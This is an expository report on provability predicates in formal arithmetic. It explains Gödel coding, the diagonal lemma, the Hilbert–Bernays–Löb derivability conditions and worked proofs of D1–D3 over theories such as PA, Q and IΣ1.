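# Reasonable proof predicates and the derivability conditions

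## What a provability predicate is and what the three conditions say

A provability predicate is a formula in the language of a formal theory that expresses that a given sentence is provable in that theory. Kurt Gödel built the first one in 1931 while proving his incompleteness theorems. Written out in full, such a formula is very long and complicated. Three facts about it, called the derivability conditions, let logicians set aside the arithmetical details and calculate with a single symbol, □, read "it is provable that". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own consistency, has a short proof from these three facts.

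### Theories, proofs and codes

A formal theory T has a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. T ⊢ φ means that some proof in T ends with φ. The most important rule below is modus ponens, which lets us infer ψ from φ→ψ and φ. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1.

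This report refers to two theories throughout. The first, Peano arithmetic (PA), has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property its language can express. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is only about sets and membership, and it is more than strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. It proves a translation of every theorem of PA, in which certain sets serve as the numbers.

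Neither theory has any vocabulary for sentences or proofs. The variables of PA range over numbers and nothing else. Gödel's way round this was to give every expression a number. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I’*, lists the original assignments: the symbol 0 gets 1, the successor sign f gets 3, negation 5, "or" 7, "for all" 9, the two brackets 11 and 13, and the variables get larger primes and their powers. A string whose symbols have the numbers n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on then has the code 2^n₁ × 3^n₂ × 5^n₃ × …

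The formal name of the number one, f0, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and the name of two, ff0, has the code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Factorising the number recovers the string. The same method, applied to a sequence of codes, encodes a whole proof as one number. These numbers are enormous for all but the shortest strings, but nobody needs to compute them. Other schemes work equally well as long as encoding and decoding are both mechanical. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ and also, inside T, for the term that names that code.

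### From "p is a proof of x" to "x is provable"

Once formulas and proofs are coded as numbers, "x is a proof of y" is a relation between two numbers, and a computation can check whether it holds. This relation is the forty-fifth of the 46 definitions in Gödel's paper. A formula Prf(p, x) represents it in T. If the number n codes a proof of φ, then T proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝), and if it does not, T proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝).

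The forty-sixth definition is provability itself. Pr(x) means that some p satisfies Prf(p, x), which adds one unbounded quantifier. Logicians call a sentence Σ1 if it asserts, as Pr(⌜φ⌝) does, that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists. "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is another example. If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search eventually finds a witness, which can be converted into a proof in T. If it is false, the search runs forever, and T may not prove its negation. So T proves Pr(⌜φ⌝) whenever φ is a theorem, but T need not prove ¬Pr(⌜φ⌝) when φ is not a theorem.

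In most of the literature, "proof predicate" and "provability predicate" both name the formula Pr, though a few authors reserve "proof predicate" for the two-place Prf. The definition used here is from Kurahashi (2019), *A note on derivability conditions*: Pr is a provability predicate of T if PA proves Pr(⌜φ⌝) for exactly those φ that T proves. Such a predicate is *reasonable* if it also satisfies the three derivability conditions.

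### Sentences about their own codes

Since T can discuss codes, it can discuss the codes of sentences that are themselves about codes, and here self-reference gets in. The general tool is the diagonal lemma: for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Under Gödel's coding, a sentence D cannot contain the name of its own code, because the name of a number n in PA has n + 1 symbols and the code of a sentence is always greater than the sentence's length. We can instead describe the code in D. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula obtained by substituting the name of n for the free variable in the formula with code m. This operation is mechanical, so PA can compute it. As an example, take the property "x is even".

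1. Let B(x) be the formula "sub(x, x) is even", and let b be its code.
2. Let D be the sentence B(b), that is, "sub(b, b) is even".
3. To find the number sub(b, b), take the formula with code b, which is B(x), and put the name of b for x. The result is D. So sub(b, b) is the code of D.

PA can formalize the computation in the third step, so it proves D ↔ "⌜D⌝ is even". In Gödel's coding every code has a factor of 2, so D is true and PA proves it. The same construction works for any formula in place of "x is even". Using ¬Pr(x) gives the Gödel sentence G, which T proves equivalent to its own unprovability, and using Pr(x) gives the Henkin sentence, which T proves equivalent to its own provability.

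The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against reading too much into the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property. The example supports this caution. The lemma gives an equivalence in truth value between two different sentences with different codes, one containing the short description sub(b, b) and the other an extremely long numeral. Everything that follows requires only this equivalence.

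### The three conditions

Write □φ for Pr(⌜φ⌝). The abbreviation is slightly deceptive, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, because φ looks like a part of □φ when only the name of its code occurs there. Propositional logic alone therefore gives no link between □φ and □ψ, even when φ and ψ are trivially equivalent. Any such link has to come from the conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
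- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 requires that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, and that proof has some code n. PA proves Prf(n, ⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) by computation, and therefore proves that some p satisfies Prf(p, ⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝), which is □(2 + 2 = 4). Kurahashi's definition of a provability predicate already guarantees D1 for T containing PA, so in practice "reasonable" means that the predicate satisfies the other two conditions.

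D2 requires PA to prove that provability is closed under modus ponens. For example, let φ be "2 + 2 = 4" and ψ be "4 is even". Then PA proves that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, so does ψ. This holds because writing the two proofs one after the other and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ.

D3 is the provability of provability: □(2 + 2 = 4) → □□(2 + 2 = 4). Roughly, it requires T to carry out the argument for D1 within itself. (The Stanford entry numbers the conditions differently, with D2 and D3 exchanged.)

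The example 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't show the full strength of the last two conditions. PA proves this sentence, so applying D1 twice gives □□(2 + 2 = 4), and any implication with a provable conclusion is trivially provable. But PA also proves □(2 + 2 = 5) → □□(2 + 2 = 5), even though, if PA is consistent, there is no actual proof of 2 + 2 = 5 to compute with. The argument can assume only that some unspecified p codes such a proof, which is why D3 takes effort to prove.

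D1 and D2 combine into a frequently used rule. If T ⊢ φ→ψ, then D1 gives T ⊢ □(φ→ψ), and D2 gives T ⊢ □φ→□ψ. Provably equivalent sentences are therefore interchangeable inside the box.

A formula can satisfy all three conditions without expressing provability. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, observe that x = x satisfies them over PA. □φ then means only that a certain number equals itself, so every instance of D1, D2 and D3 holds trivially. Sources differ on whether such a formula counts as a provability predicate. The entry *Provability predicate* on the discussion site LessWrong applies the term to any formula that meets the conditions, explicitly including one that is always true. Under Kurahashi's definition, x = x is not a provability predicate, because it holds of non-theorems, so the question of whether it is reasonable does not arise.

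### Four statements that look alike

Most mistakes with □ come from sliding between four claims. For PA, which proves no false Σ1 sentences, they come out as follows.

| Claim | In words | Which φ satisfy it when T is PA |
|---|---|---|
| T ⊢ φ | T proves φ | the theorems |
| T ⊢ □φ | T proves that φ has a proof | the theorems |
| T ⊢ φ→□φ | T proves that if φ holds, φ has a proof | all Σ1 sentences and some others, but not G |
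| T ⊢ □φ→φ | T proves that if φ has a proof, φ holds | the theorems |

By D1, if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. The converse is not among the conditions and requires the assumption that T is Σ1-sound, meaning that it proves no false Σ1 sentence. Under this assumption, if T proves □φ, then □φ is true, so T proves φ. Without it, the converse can fail. An example is the theory obtained by adding the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA. If PA is consistent, so is the new theory, because PA cannot refute that axiom. The new theory proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it proves 0 = 1 itself. It follows that it proves □φ for every φ, but because it is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1.

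The third claim, φ→□φ, comes from misreading D1 as an implication. D1 applies only to theorems, so one cannot merely assume φ, apply D1 to obtain □φ, and conclude φ→□φ. The Gödel sentence G is a counterexample. Suppose PA proved G→□G. PA also proves G→¬□G, so it would prove ¬G, and with it □G. By Σ1-soundness G would then have a proof, and PA would prove both G and ¬G. PA does prove φ→□φ when φ is a Σ1 sentence, and D3 is a special case of this because □φ is itself a Σ1 sentence.

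The implication □φ→φ means that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. The collection of all its instances is called the reflection schema, which is not one of the derivability conditions and does not follow from them. When φ is ⊥, the implication becomes □⊥→⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. A consistent T with a reasonable predicate cannot prove that statement. Gödel made this observation in a 1933 note, which Halbach and Visser quote. PA proves □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4, but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. It does not prove □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such an implication only for sentences it can already prove, as Henk notes in *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*.

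So for PA, three of the four claims hold for the same sentences, which probably explains some of the confusion. Someone reasoning outside PA who takes it to be sound can see that these claims agree, but PA itself cannot prove □φ→φ for any φ it does not prove.

### Where the conditions came from

Gödel only sketched the proof of his second theorem in 1931 and announced a sequel with the details. The result soon won wide recognition, and according to Zach he never wrote the sequel. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. In Kurahashi's presentation, their conditions were the rule from φ→ψ to □φ→□ψ, the principle that if a formula with a free variable is provable then so are its numerical instances, and the requirement that, for every basic computable function f, T prove that if f(x) = 0 then this equation is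 provable. The modern list grew out of a different problem. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or independent. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that it depends on the formula chosen to express provability, and produced contrived predicates with opposite answers. Henkin objected in a review that neither predicate really expressed provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that the sentence is provable when the standard predicate is used. His paper has five conditions. Four come from Hilbert and Bernays, including D1 and D2, and the fifth is D3, which Löb derives from two of the others. His main argument uses only D1, D2 and D3, and later authors kept those. Kurahashi proved that neither the Hilbert–Bernays conditions nor Löb's three imply the other set.

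## Writing the predicate and checking the first two conditions

The proofs of D1 and D2 depend on the details of Pr, so we must write the formula first. We choose codes for sequences, write a formula that recognises axioms, write another that checks each line of a proof, and then put "there is a p" in front.

The running example is a tiny theory whose only symbols are A, B and →. Its axioms are A and A→B, and its only rule is modus ponens. It has a three-line proof of B: A, A→B, B. This theory cannot express statements about numbers, so the formulas about its proofs are formulas of PA.

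### Choosing a coding

Give B the number 1, → the number 2 and A the number 3, an order that keeps the results small. With Gödel's prime powers, the formula A has the code 2³ = 8 and B has the code 2¹ = 2. The formula A→B is the sequence 3, 2, 1, so its code is 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. The proof is the sequence 8, 360, 2, and its code is

p = 2⁸ × 3³⁶⁰ × 5²,

a number with 176 digits.

The choice of coding is free, as long as it provides a formula for "the i-th entry of the sequence p" and T proves the basic facts about entries. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, carried out the whole construction in the proof assistant Lean, and they count the lack of a canonical coding among the main nuisances.

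PA's language has addition and multiplication but no exponentiation, so 2⁸ × 3³⁶⁰ × 5² is not an expression of PA. Gödel instead used remainders to code sequences. Two numbers a and b code a sequence whose i-th entry, counting from 0, is the remainder when we divide a by 1 + (i + 1)b. For example, the pair (23, 2) codes the sequence 2, 3, 2, because these are the remainders when we divide 23 by 3, 5 and 7. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that suitable a and b exist for every finite sequence. A pairing function then combines the two numbers into one. The lecture notes from TU Wien (2026) use the function that sends (x, y) to the z with 2z = (x + y)(x + y + 1) + 2y, which turns (23, 2) into 327.

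Once PA can handle sequences, it can define exponentiation by describing the sequence of successive powers, so the prime coding is available after all. More generally, *On the Theory of Self-Reference* (Rautenberg 2010) proves that PA can define every primitive recursive function (roughly, every function computable with loops whose length is fixed in advance) and can prove the function's defining equations.

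### Recognising axioms

In the toy theory, the formula for "x is an axiom" is x = 8 ∨ x = 360. A similar list works for any theory with finitely many axioms.

A theory like PA has infinitely many logical axioms and infinitely many induction axioms, but they follow finitely many patterns. One logical pattern is ψ→(χ→ψ). The Open Logic Project's *Axiomatic Derivations* (2026) tests whether n codes an instance by searching for numbers b and c below n that code sentences ψ and χ such that n codes ψ→(χ→ψ). The search can stop at n because a part of a formula has a smaller code than the whole. A similar test for induction axioms searches for a formula B with a code below n such that n codes "if B holds of 0, and B passes from each number to the next, then B holds of every number".

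The description of the axioms is the only part we can't choose freely. There must be an algorithm that recognises the axioms and a formula that expresses it in T. Kurahashi, following Solomon Feferman, starts from a formula τ(x) that PA proves for exactly those numbers that code axioms, and builds Prf from τ. If τ is Σ1, so is the resulting Pr. Saitou and Noguchi require slightly more: both "x is an axiom" and "x is not an axiom" must be expressible as Σ1 formulas, so that a search can confirm whichever is true.

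Two formulas can define the same set of axioms even when T cannot prove them equivalent. The properties of Pr therefore depend on τ as well as the set of axioms. For example, Feferman found an unusual formula that correctly defines PA's axioms but for which D3 fails.

### Checking every line

Let imp(a, b) be the code of the implication from the formula coded by a to the formula coded by b. In the toy theory, imp(8, 2) = 360. Write pᵢ for the i-th entry of p. Then Prf(p, x) is the conjunction of three clauses:

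1. p codes a sequence of some length n greater than 0.
2. The last entry of p is x.
3. For every i < n, either pᵢ is a logical axiom, or pᵢ is an axiom of T, or there are j, k < i with pₖ = imp(pⱼ, pᵢ), or pᵢ follows from some earlier entry by a rule for quantifiers.

The third possibility in clause 3 is modus ponens. The formula does not have to record which earlier lines were used, because it can quantify over all of them.

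For the toy proof, the exponents in p are 8, 360 and 2. The entries 8 and 360 are on the list of axioms. The entry 2 isn't, so it must follow from earlier entries by modus ponens. It does, with j = 0 and k = 1, because imp(8, 2) = 360, which is entry 1. The last entry is 2, the code of B, so Prf(p, 2) holds. If we put B first instead, as in 2² × 3⁸ × 5³⁶⁰, the check fails at entry 0, since 2 is not an axiom and no entry comes before it.

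Any proof calculus will also do, provided it is sound and complete for first-order logic. The TU Wien notes use four logical axiom schemes and two rules, which keeps Prf short but makes actual proofs very long. Natural deduction is closer to how people argue, but its proofs contain temporary assumptions, which the formula would have to track. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, proves that natural deduction and list-style proofs yield the same theorems, then uses list-style proofs for the predicate.

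Finally, we define Pr(x) as "there is a p such that Prf(p, x)". The quantifiers inside Prf range only over positions in the sequence or over codes smaller than a given one, so checking a particular p always terminates, but the search for p is unbounded. If the formula for axioms also contains an unbounded search, we can merge it with the search for p, and Pr is still Σ1.

### Proving D1

Suppose T ⊢ φ, and let n be the code of an actual proof of φ. T proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by computation, as in the example of 2 + 2 = 4, and therefore proves □φ.

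T can carry out this computation because it proves every true sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded, such as "for all i ≤ 2". The axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), where s is the successor. Since 1 is s(0), T proves 2 + 1 = 3 by the steps 2 + s(0) = s(2 + 0) = s(2) = 3. Every true sum, product or inequality of particular numbers has a similar proof. A claim about all i ≤ 2 reduces to three separate claims, because T proves that i ≤ 2 holds exactly when i is 0, 1 or 2. To prove that some i ≤ 2 has a property, T only needs to prove it for one of these numbers. Proofs of more complex sentences are built up from proofs about their simplest parts.

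None of this uses the induction axioms, so D1 holds even for Robinson arithmetic (Q), as Rautenberg notes. Q has the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication but no induction. It proves every numerical instance of x + y = y + x, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but is too weak to prove the general law. The TU Wien notes show this by adding two objects a and b to the natural numbers, each its own successor, with a + b = a and b + a = b. The enlarged structure satisfies all of Q's axioms but not the commutative law.

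D1 guarantees only that a proof of □φ exists. The numeral for the code of the three-line toy proof would have more than 10¹⁷⁵ symbols, so the derivation is too long to write out. Bailitis proves D1 another way, without computing with such numerals. He goes through the proof of φ line by line and shows that T proves □ψ for each line ψ. If ψ is an axiom, T proves that it has a one-line proof. If ψ follows by modus ponens, D2 gives □ψ from the boxed versions of the two earlier lines.

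### Proving D2

To prove D2, we argue inside T about proofs that are not given explicitly. We assume □(φ→ψ) and □φ. Then some u codes a proof of φ→ψ, and some v codes a proof of φ. Let w be the sequence consisting of the entries of u, then the entries of v, then ⌜ψ⌝. We need to show Prf(w, ⌜ψ⌝).

The last entry is right by construction. The other entries fall into three groups:

- **The entries from u.** Each has the same position in w as in u, with the same entries before it, so whatever justified it in u still does.
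- **The entries from v.** Each has moved along by the length of u. If it followed from entries j and k of v, it now follows from the entries of w at j and k plus that length.
- **The final entry ⌜ψ⌝.** It follows by modus ponens from the last entry of u, which is ⌜φ→ψ⌝, and the last entry of v, which is ⌜φ⌝.

So w codes a proof of ψ, and T ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). In the toy theory, u could be 2³⁶⁰, the one-line proof of A→B, and v could be 2⁸, the one-line proof of A. Then w is 2³⁶⁰ × 3⁸ × 5², a proof of B with the first two lines in the opposite order from before.

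For the particular numbers 2³⁶⁰ and 2⁸, the computation from D1 would be enough. But in D2 the letters u and v are variables, and T must prove that w exists whatever u and v are. A formula for joining sequences could give the right answer for every particular pair, while T still failed to prove the general statement (just as Q fails to prove x + y = y + x). This is where induction comes in. T needs the following facts:

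- **Extension.** For every sequence and every number x, there is a longer sequence with the same entries followed by x.
- **Joining.** For all sequences u and v, there is a sequence consisting of u followed by v. The proof is by induction on how much of v has been added, and each step is an extension.
- **Positions.** Every position in w is below the length of u, or is that length plus a position in v, or is the last one. This uses ordinary laws such as the associativity and commutativity of addition, and T proves those by induction as well.

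Extending a sequence is difficult when the coding uses remainders. Changing the length may require a new a and a new b, so T has to prove a version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Part of that proof is an induction showing that any finite list of numbers has a common multiple. With prime powers, T has to prove that factorisation into primes is unique. PA is more than enough for these proofs. The TU Wien notes require only that T include IΣ1, which is Q together with induction for Σ1 formulas. This induction applies to the joining statement because "there is a sequence that consists of u and the first k entries of v" is Σ1.

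The idea of D2 takes one sentence to state, but a complete derivation is laborious. Bailitis simplified the derivation by adding symbols for list operations to the language, with axioms for length, entries and joining, but he still needed more than twenty auxiliary facts about numbers and lists, some proved by induction. Saitou and Noguchi avoided most formal derivations by using the completeness theorem for first-order logic, by which T proves every sentence that holds in all structures satisfying T's axioms. They took an arbitrary structure satisfying IΣ1, assumed it contained suitable u and v, and found w in it by ordinary mathematical reasoning.

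This argument for D2 does not depend on the structure of φ or ψ. PA therefore proves a single sentence covering all codes x and y, as Rautenberg points out, whereas D2 requires only a separate theorem for each pair of sentences.

D1 and D2 together let us put a box on each premise and on the conclusion of any argument in T with finitely many premises. For two premises, if T ⊢ φ→(ψ→χ), then D1 gives T ⊢ □(φ→(ψ→χ)), and two uses of D2 give T ⊢ □φ→(□ψ→□χ). It follows that T proves □(φ∧ψ)↔(□φ∧□ψ). Kurahashi shows that this rule, taken for every finite number of premises including none, is equivalent to D1 and D2 combined.

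### When T proves □φ but not φ

The converse of D1 is the rule that if T ⊢ □φ, then T ⊢ φ. Σ1-soundness guarantees this rule. Saitou and Noguchi call the rule Kreisel's condition, a name they take from Albert Visser, and treat it as the syntactic counterpart of Σ1-soundness.

Consistency alone is not enough. The earlier counterexample, which we will call T, is PA with the extra axiom "PA proves 0 = 1", and is usually written PA + ¬Con(PA). We can now justify two steps of that example. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the extra axiom, because it would then prove Con(PA), contradicting the second incompleteness theorem. And T proves that any proof of ⊥ in PA is also a proof of ⊥ in T, because the formula for T's axioms is the one for PA's axioms with "or x = ⌜¬Con(PA)⌝" added, so every line allowed in a PA proof is also allowed in a T proof. Therefore T ⊢ □⊥, although T does not prove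 ⊥. In *PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Solovay (2004) uses this theory as an example of a consistent theory that proves a false sentence. For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, he suggests starting from Q instead.

For each number n, the check that n codes a proof of ⊥ fails, so T proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜⊥⌝) by the kind of computation used for D1. As Yan Sheng explains on a mathematics blog, T proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and also proves for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not code one. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these results. In a structure that satisfies T's axioms, any p that satisfies Prf(p, ⌜⊥⌝) is an extra element, larger than every ordinary natural number, and we cannot decode it into a finite list of formulas.

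Since T proves □φ for every φ, it proves □G for its own Gödel sentence G, and therefore proves ¬G. Another message to the same list, *T + ~Con(T) Refutes Its Goedel Sentence*, makes this point. Gödel's argument that a consistent theory does not prove G still applies to T, but his argument that the theory does not refute G needs an assumption stronger than consistency.

Pr is still a provability predicate for T under Kurahashi's definition, which requires PA, rather than T, to prove Pr(⌜φ⌝) for exactly the theorems of T. PA is Σ1-sound, so if it proved □⊥, T would be inconsistent. T itself proves □⊥ only because of its false axiom.

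## Proving that provability is provable

D3 requires T to prove □φ → □□φ. For D1, we had an actual proof of φ with a particular code n, and we only needed T to prove that n codes a proof of φ. For D3, we must reason within T, assuming only that some p codes a proof of φ, and conclude that T proves the sentence "some p codes a proof of φ". A proof in T is finite, so it can't contain a separate computation for each of the infinitely many values of p. We need a single argument that covers every p.

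D3 is a strong requirement, as the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) illustrates. Any structure that satisfies its axioms contains a p, larger than every ordinary number, that satisfies Prf(p, ⌜⊥⌝). By D3, the structure must also contain a "proof" that p passes the check. Nobody could run that check, because the number of steps is also larger than every ordinary number, but the theory can still prove by induction that the second "proof" exists.

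### From D3 to all Σ1 sentences

The standard way to prove D3 is to prove a more general claim, *provable Σ1-completeness*, which says that T proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. D3 follows because □φ is a Σ1 sentence. The general claim is easier to prove than the special case because we can use induction on the structure of σ, starting with equations and adding connectives and quantifiers one at a time.

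If σ has only bounded quantifiers, σ → □σ is easy to prove in T because, as Kurahashi notes, T decides every such sentence. If T proves σ, then by D1 it proves □σ, and therefore σ → □σ. If T proves ¬σ, then σ → □σ follows immediately. An unbounded "there is a p" is harder, because T must then prove the implication for the rest of the formula with p as a variable.

Deriving D3 from provable Σ1-completeness depends on Pr being Σ1. Feferman's unusual predicate for PA satisfies provable Σ1-completeness, but D3 fails for it because the predicate is not a Σ1 formula, so the property does not cover □φ. Provable Σ1-completeness is also not necessary for D3, since Kurahashi describes a Σ1 predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 without it.

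### The numeral of x

Suppose we want T to prove that if x is 2, then it is provable that x is 2. The correct way to write this is x = 2 → □(ẋ = 2). The dot means that we replace x with the name of its value, so ⌜ẋ = 2⌝ is the code of "2 = 2" when x is 2, and the code of "5 = 2" when x is 5. Writing x = 2 → □(x = 2) would be a mistake, because ⌜x = 2⌝ is the code of one fixed formula with a free variable, and a proof of that formula would show that every number is 2.

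T can compute the dotted codes by recursion. The numeral of 0 is the symbol 0, and the numeral of x + 1 is the successor symbol s applied to the numeral of x. So T proves that s(ẋ) is the numeral of x + 1, and the proof below uses this at every step.

We also need a version of the earlier rule about provable implications that works for variables:

If T ⊢ ∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)), then T ⊢ ∀x(□φ(ẋ) → □ψ(ẋ)).

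We call this *uniform monotonicity*. The standard predicate has this property. Given an actual proof of ∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)), T proves that, for every x, this proof can be extended to a proof of φ(ẋ) → ψ(ẋ). T also proves that if φ(ẋ) has a proof, then joining the two proofs and applying modus ponens gives a proof of ψ(ẋ), as for D2. The same argument works with two premises. With no premises, it shows that if T ⊢ ∀xφ(x), then T ⊢ ∀x□φ(ẋ).

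### Addition worked in full

We want T to prove that x + y = z implies □(ẋ + ẏ = ż). Fix x, and let A(y) be the formula

□(ẋ + ẏ = ż), where z = x + y.

T proves A(y) for every y by induction.

1. **The case y = 0.** T has the axiom x + 0 = x, so it proves □(ẋ + 0 = ẋ) for every x. This is A(0).
2. **From y to y + 1.** Assume A(y), which is □(ẋ + ẏ = ż) with z = x + y. T proves that if x + y = z, then x + s(y) = s(z). Uniform monotonicity turns this into □(ẋ + ẏ = ż) → □(ẋ + s(ẏ) = s(ż)), so we have □(ẋ + s(ẏ) = s(ż)). But s(ẏ) is the numeral of y + 1, and s(ż) is the numeral of z + 1, which is x + (y + 1). This is A(y + 1).

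For x = 2 and y = 3, the proof inside the box is the chain 2 + 0 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5. Our proof of D1 already covered this particular chain. The induction lets T prove that there is such a chain for every y. It uses the induction axiom for A(y), which is a Σ1 formula because it asserts that a certain proof exists.

Outside the box, the argument is about a variable y and T needs induction, while inside the box T needs only the two axioms for addition. The theory inside the box can therefore be much weaker than the one outside. Kurahashi credits the general principle to Feferman, who proved it for the predicate "provable in Robinson arithmetic". So PA proves that if a Σ1 sentence is true, then Q proves it, even though Q has no induction.

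### The other cases

Multiplication uses a second induction on y. Suppose □(ẋ × ẏ = ż), where z = x × y, and let w = z + x. By the addition case, □(ż + ẋ = ẇ). T proves that if x × y = z and z + x = w, then x × s(y) = w. Since both premises are provable for these values, so is the conclusion. This gives □(ẋ × s(ẏ) = ẇ), which is the claim for y + 1.

We can split longer equations into short ones. For example, (x + y) × z = w holds exactly when some u satisfies both x + y = u and u × z = w. The inequality x < y means that x + s(u) = y for some u, and x ≠ y means that x < y or y < x.

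The cases for "and" and "or" need no induction. If T proves σ → □σ and τ → □τ, then it proves σ∧τ → □(σ∧τ), because □σ and □τ together imply □(σ∧τ). It also proves σ∨τ → □(σ∨τ), because it proves σ → σ∨τ and hence □σ → □(σ∨τ), and likewise for τ.

There can be no such step for negation, because the Gödel sentence G is equivalent to the negation of the Σ1 sentence □G, and we have seen that PA does not prove G → □G. So before starting, we push the negations inwards until they apply only to equations. A Σ1 sentence stays Σ1 when we do this, because its negations apply only to parts whose quantifiers are all bounded.

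Next, consider "for all i < y, σ(i)", and assume that T already proves σ(i) → □σ(i̇). Suppose that σ(i) holds for every i < y. We count upwards and show, for each k ≤ y, that T proves the statement for all i below k:

- When k = 0 there is no such i, and T proves the statement trivially.
- Suppose k < y and □(for all i < k̇, σ(i)). Since σ(k) is true, □σ(k̇) holds as well. T proves that if σ holds for everything below k and also for k, then it holds for everything below k + 1. So we can combine the two boxed sentences into □(for all i < s(k̇), σ(i)).

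The case k = y is what we wanted. We need induction because we are combining y separate proofs into one, and y is a variable, so applying the rule for "and" a fixed number of times would not be enough.

The leading "there is" is the easiest case. Suppose some x satisfies σ(x). Then □σ(ẋ) holds. T proves that σ(x) implies "there is a v such that σ(v)", so □(there is a v such that σ(v)) follows by uniform monotonicity. Since x does not occur in this conclusion, it doesn't matter which x we started with. A bounded "there is an i < y" is handled the same way, with i < y added as a conjunct.

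Written out in full, Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝) consists of equations, connectives and quantifiers of the kinds just covered, so T proves Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝) → □Prf(ṗ, ⌜φ⌝). Adding the leading "there is a p" gives D3, □φ → □□φ.

### Doing it with one premise at a time

This proof uses only a few properties of Pr. In his lecture notes, Wilfried Buchholz isolated them as a single condition, uniform monotonicity for every number of premises, and derived both D2 and provable Σ1-completeness from it. Kurahashi sharpened the second result by showing that D1 and uniform monotonicity with one premise, the version displayed above, already yield provable Σ1-completeness, with free variables allowed. He also showed that this assumption is strictly weaker than Buchholz's. So if Pr is Σ1, D3 follows from D1 and one-premise monotonicity.

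The restriction to one premise blocks several of the steps above, because we can no longer combine □σ and □τ into □(σ∧τ). Kurahashi avoids this problem by never taking a conjunction apart. He first removes the bounded quantifiers with a theorem of Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam, by which PA proves every Σ1 formula equivalent to existential quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free formula. He then rewrites the quantifier-free part as a disjunction of conjunctions of equations and treats each conjunction as a unit. The simplest conjunctions contain only equations between variables, such as z = x. These are easy because T proves □(ż = ż), and if z and x are the same number, they have the same numeral. He then introduces sums and products one at a time, carrying the rest of the conjunction along.

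Multiplication becomes harder this way. The earlier step needed one boxed sentence about x × y and another about adding x. Kurahashi instead proves a stronger statement about x × y + w for all w, so that whatever remains to be added is already in the same equation. This requires an induction inside an induction. He works over PA, where every formula has an induction axiom, so he does not have to keep the induction formulas simple.

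### How much induction D3 needs

Every induction in the longer proof was on a Σ1 formula, so IΣ1 is enough, but a weaker theory also works. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that with the usual codings all three conditions already hold in elementary arithmetic, which consists of Q, induction for formulas with only bounded quantifiers, and an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. Exponentiation helps because it bounds the proofs we are looking for. Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993), in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic*, sketch a calculation showing that if a formula with bounded quantifiers is true of some numbers, it has a proof whose code is below an exponential bound in the largest of them. The unbounded "there is a proof" can then be replaced by a bounded one, so the weaker induction applies.

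D3 can fail in a theory with no induction at all. In 2010, Carl Mummert asked the foundations of mathematics mailing list for a published proof that one of the conditions fails for Q. Auerbach (2010), in *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic*, replied that D3 is the one that fails and pointed to two papers by Robert Jeroslow from the early 1970s. His informal explanation is that the definition of a proof is itself inductive, line after line, and a theory without induction is too weak to handle it. Proofs that Q does not prove its own consistency therefore need other methods. Bezboruah and Shepherdson gave a proof that constructs a special algebraic structure, which they described as an example of how not to do it.

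S¹₂ lies between Q and PA, and Samuel Buss designed it to capture reasoning with polynomial-time computations. *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain* (2019) gives its induction rule: if φ holds for 0, and φ holds for x whenever it holds for x/2 rounded down, then φ holds for every number. Halving takes 20 steps to get from a million to 0, whereas ordinary induction takes a million. The rule applies only to Σ₁ᵇ formulas. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) explains that this class is defined by counting alternations of bounded quantifiers, ignoring quantifiers whose bound is the length of a number. Roughly, a Σ₁ᵇ formula expresses that there is a number, not too long, with a property that can be checked in polynomial time.

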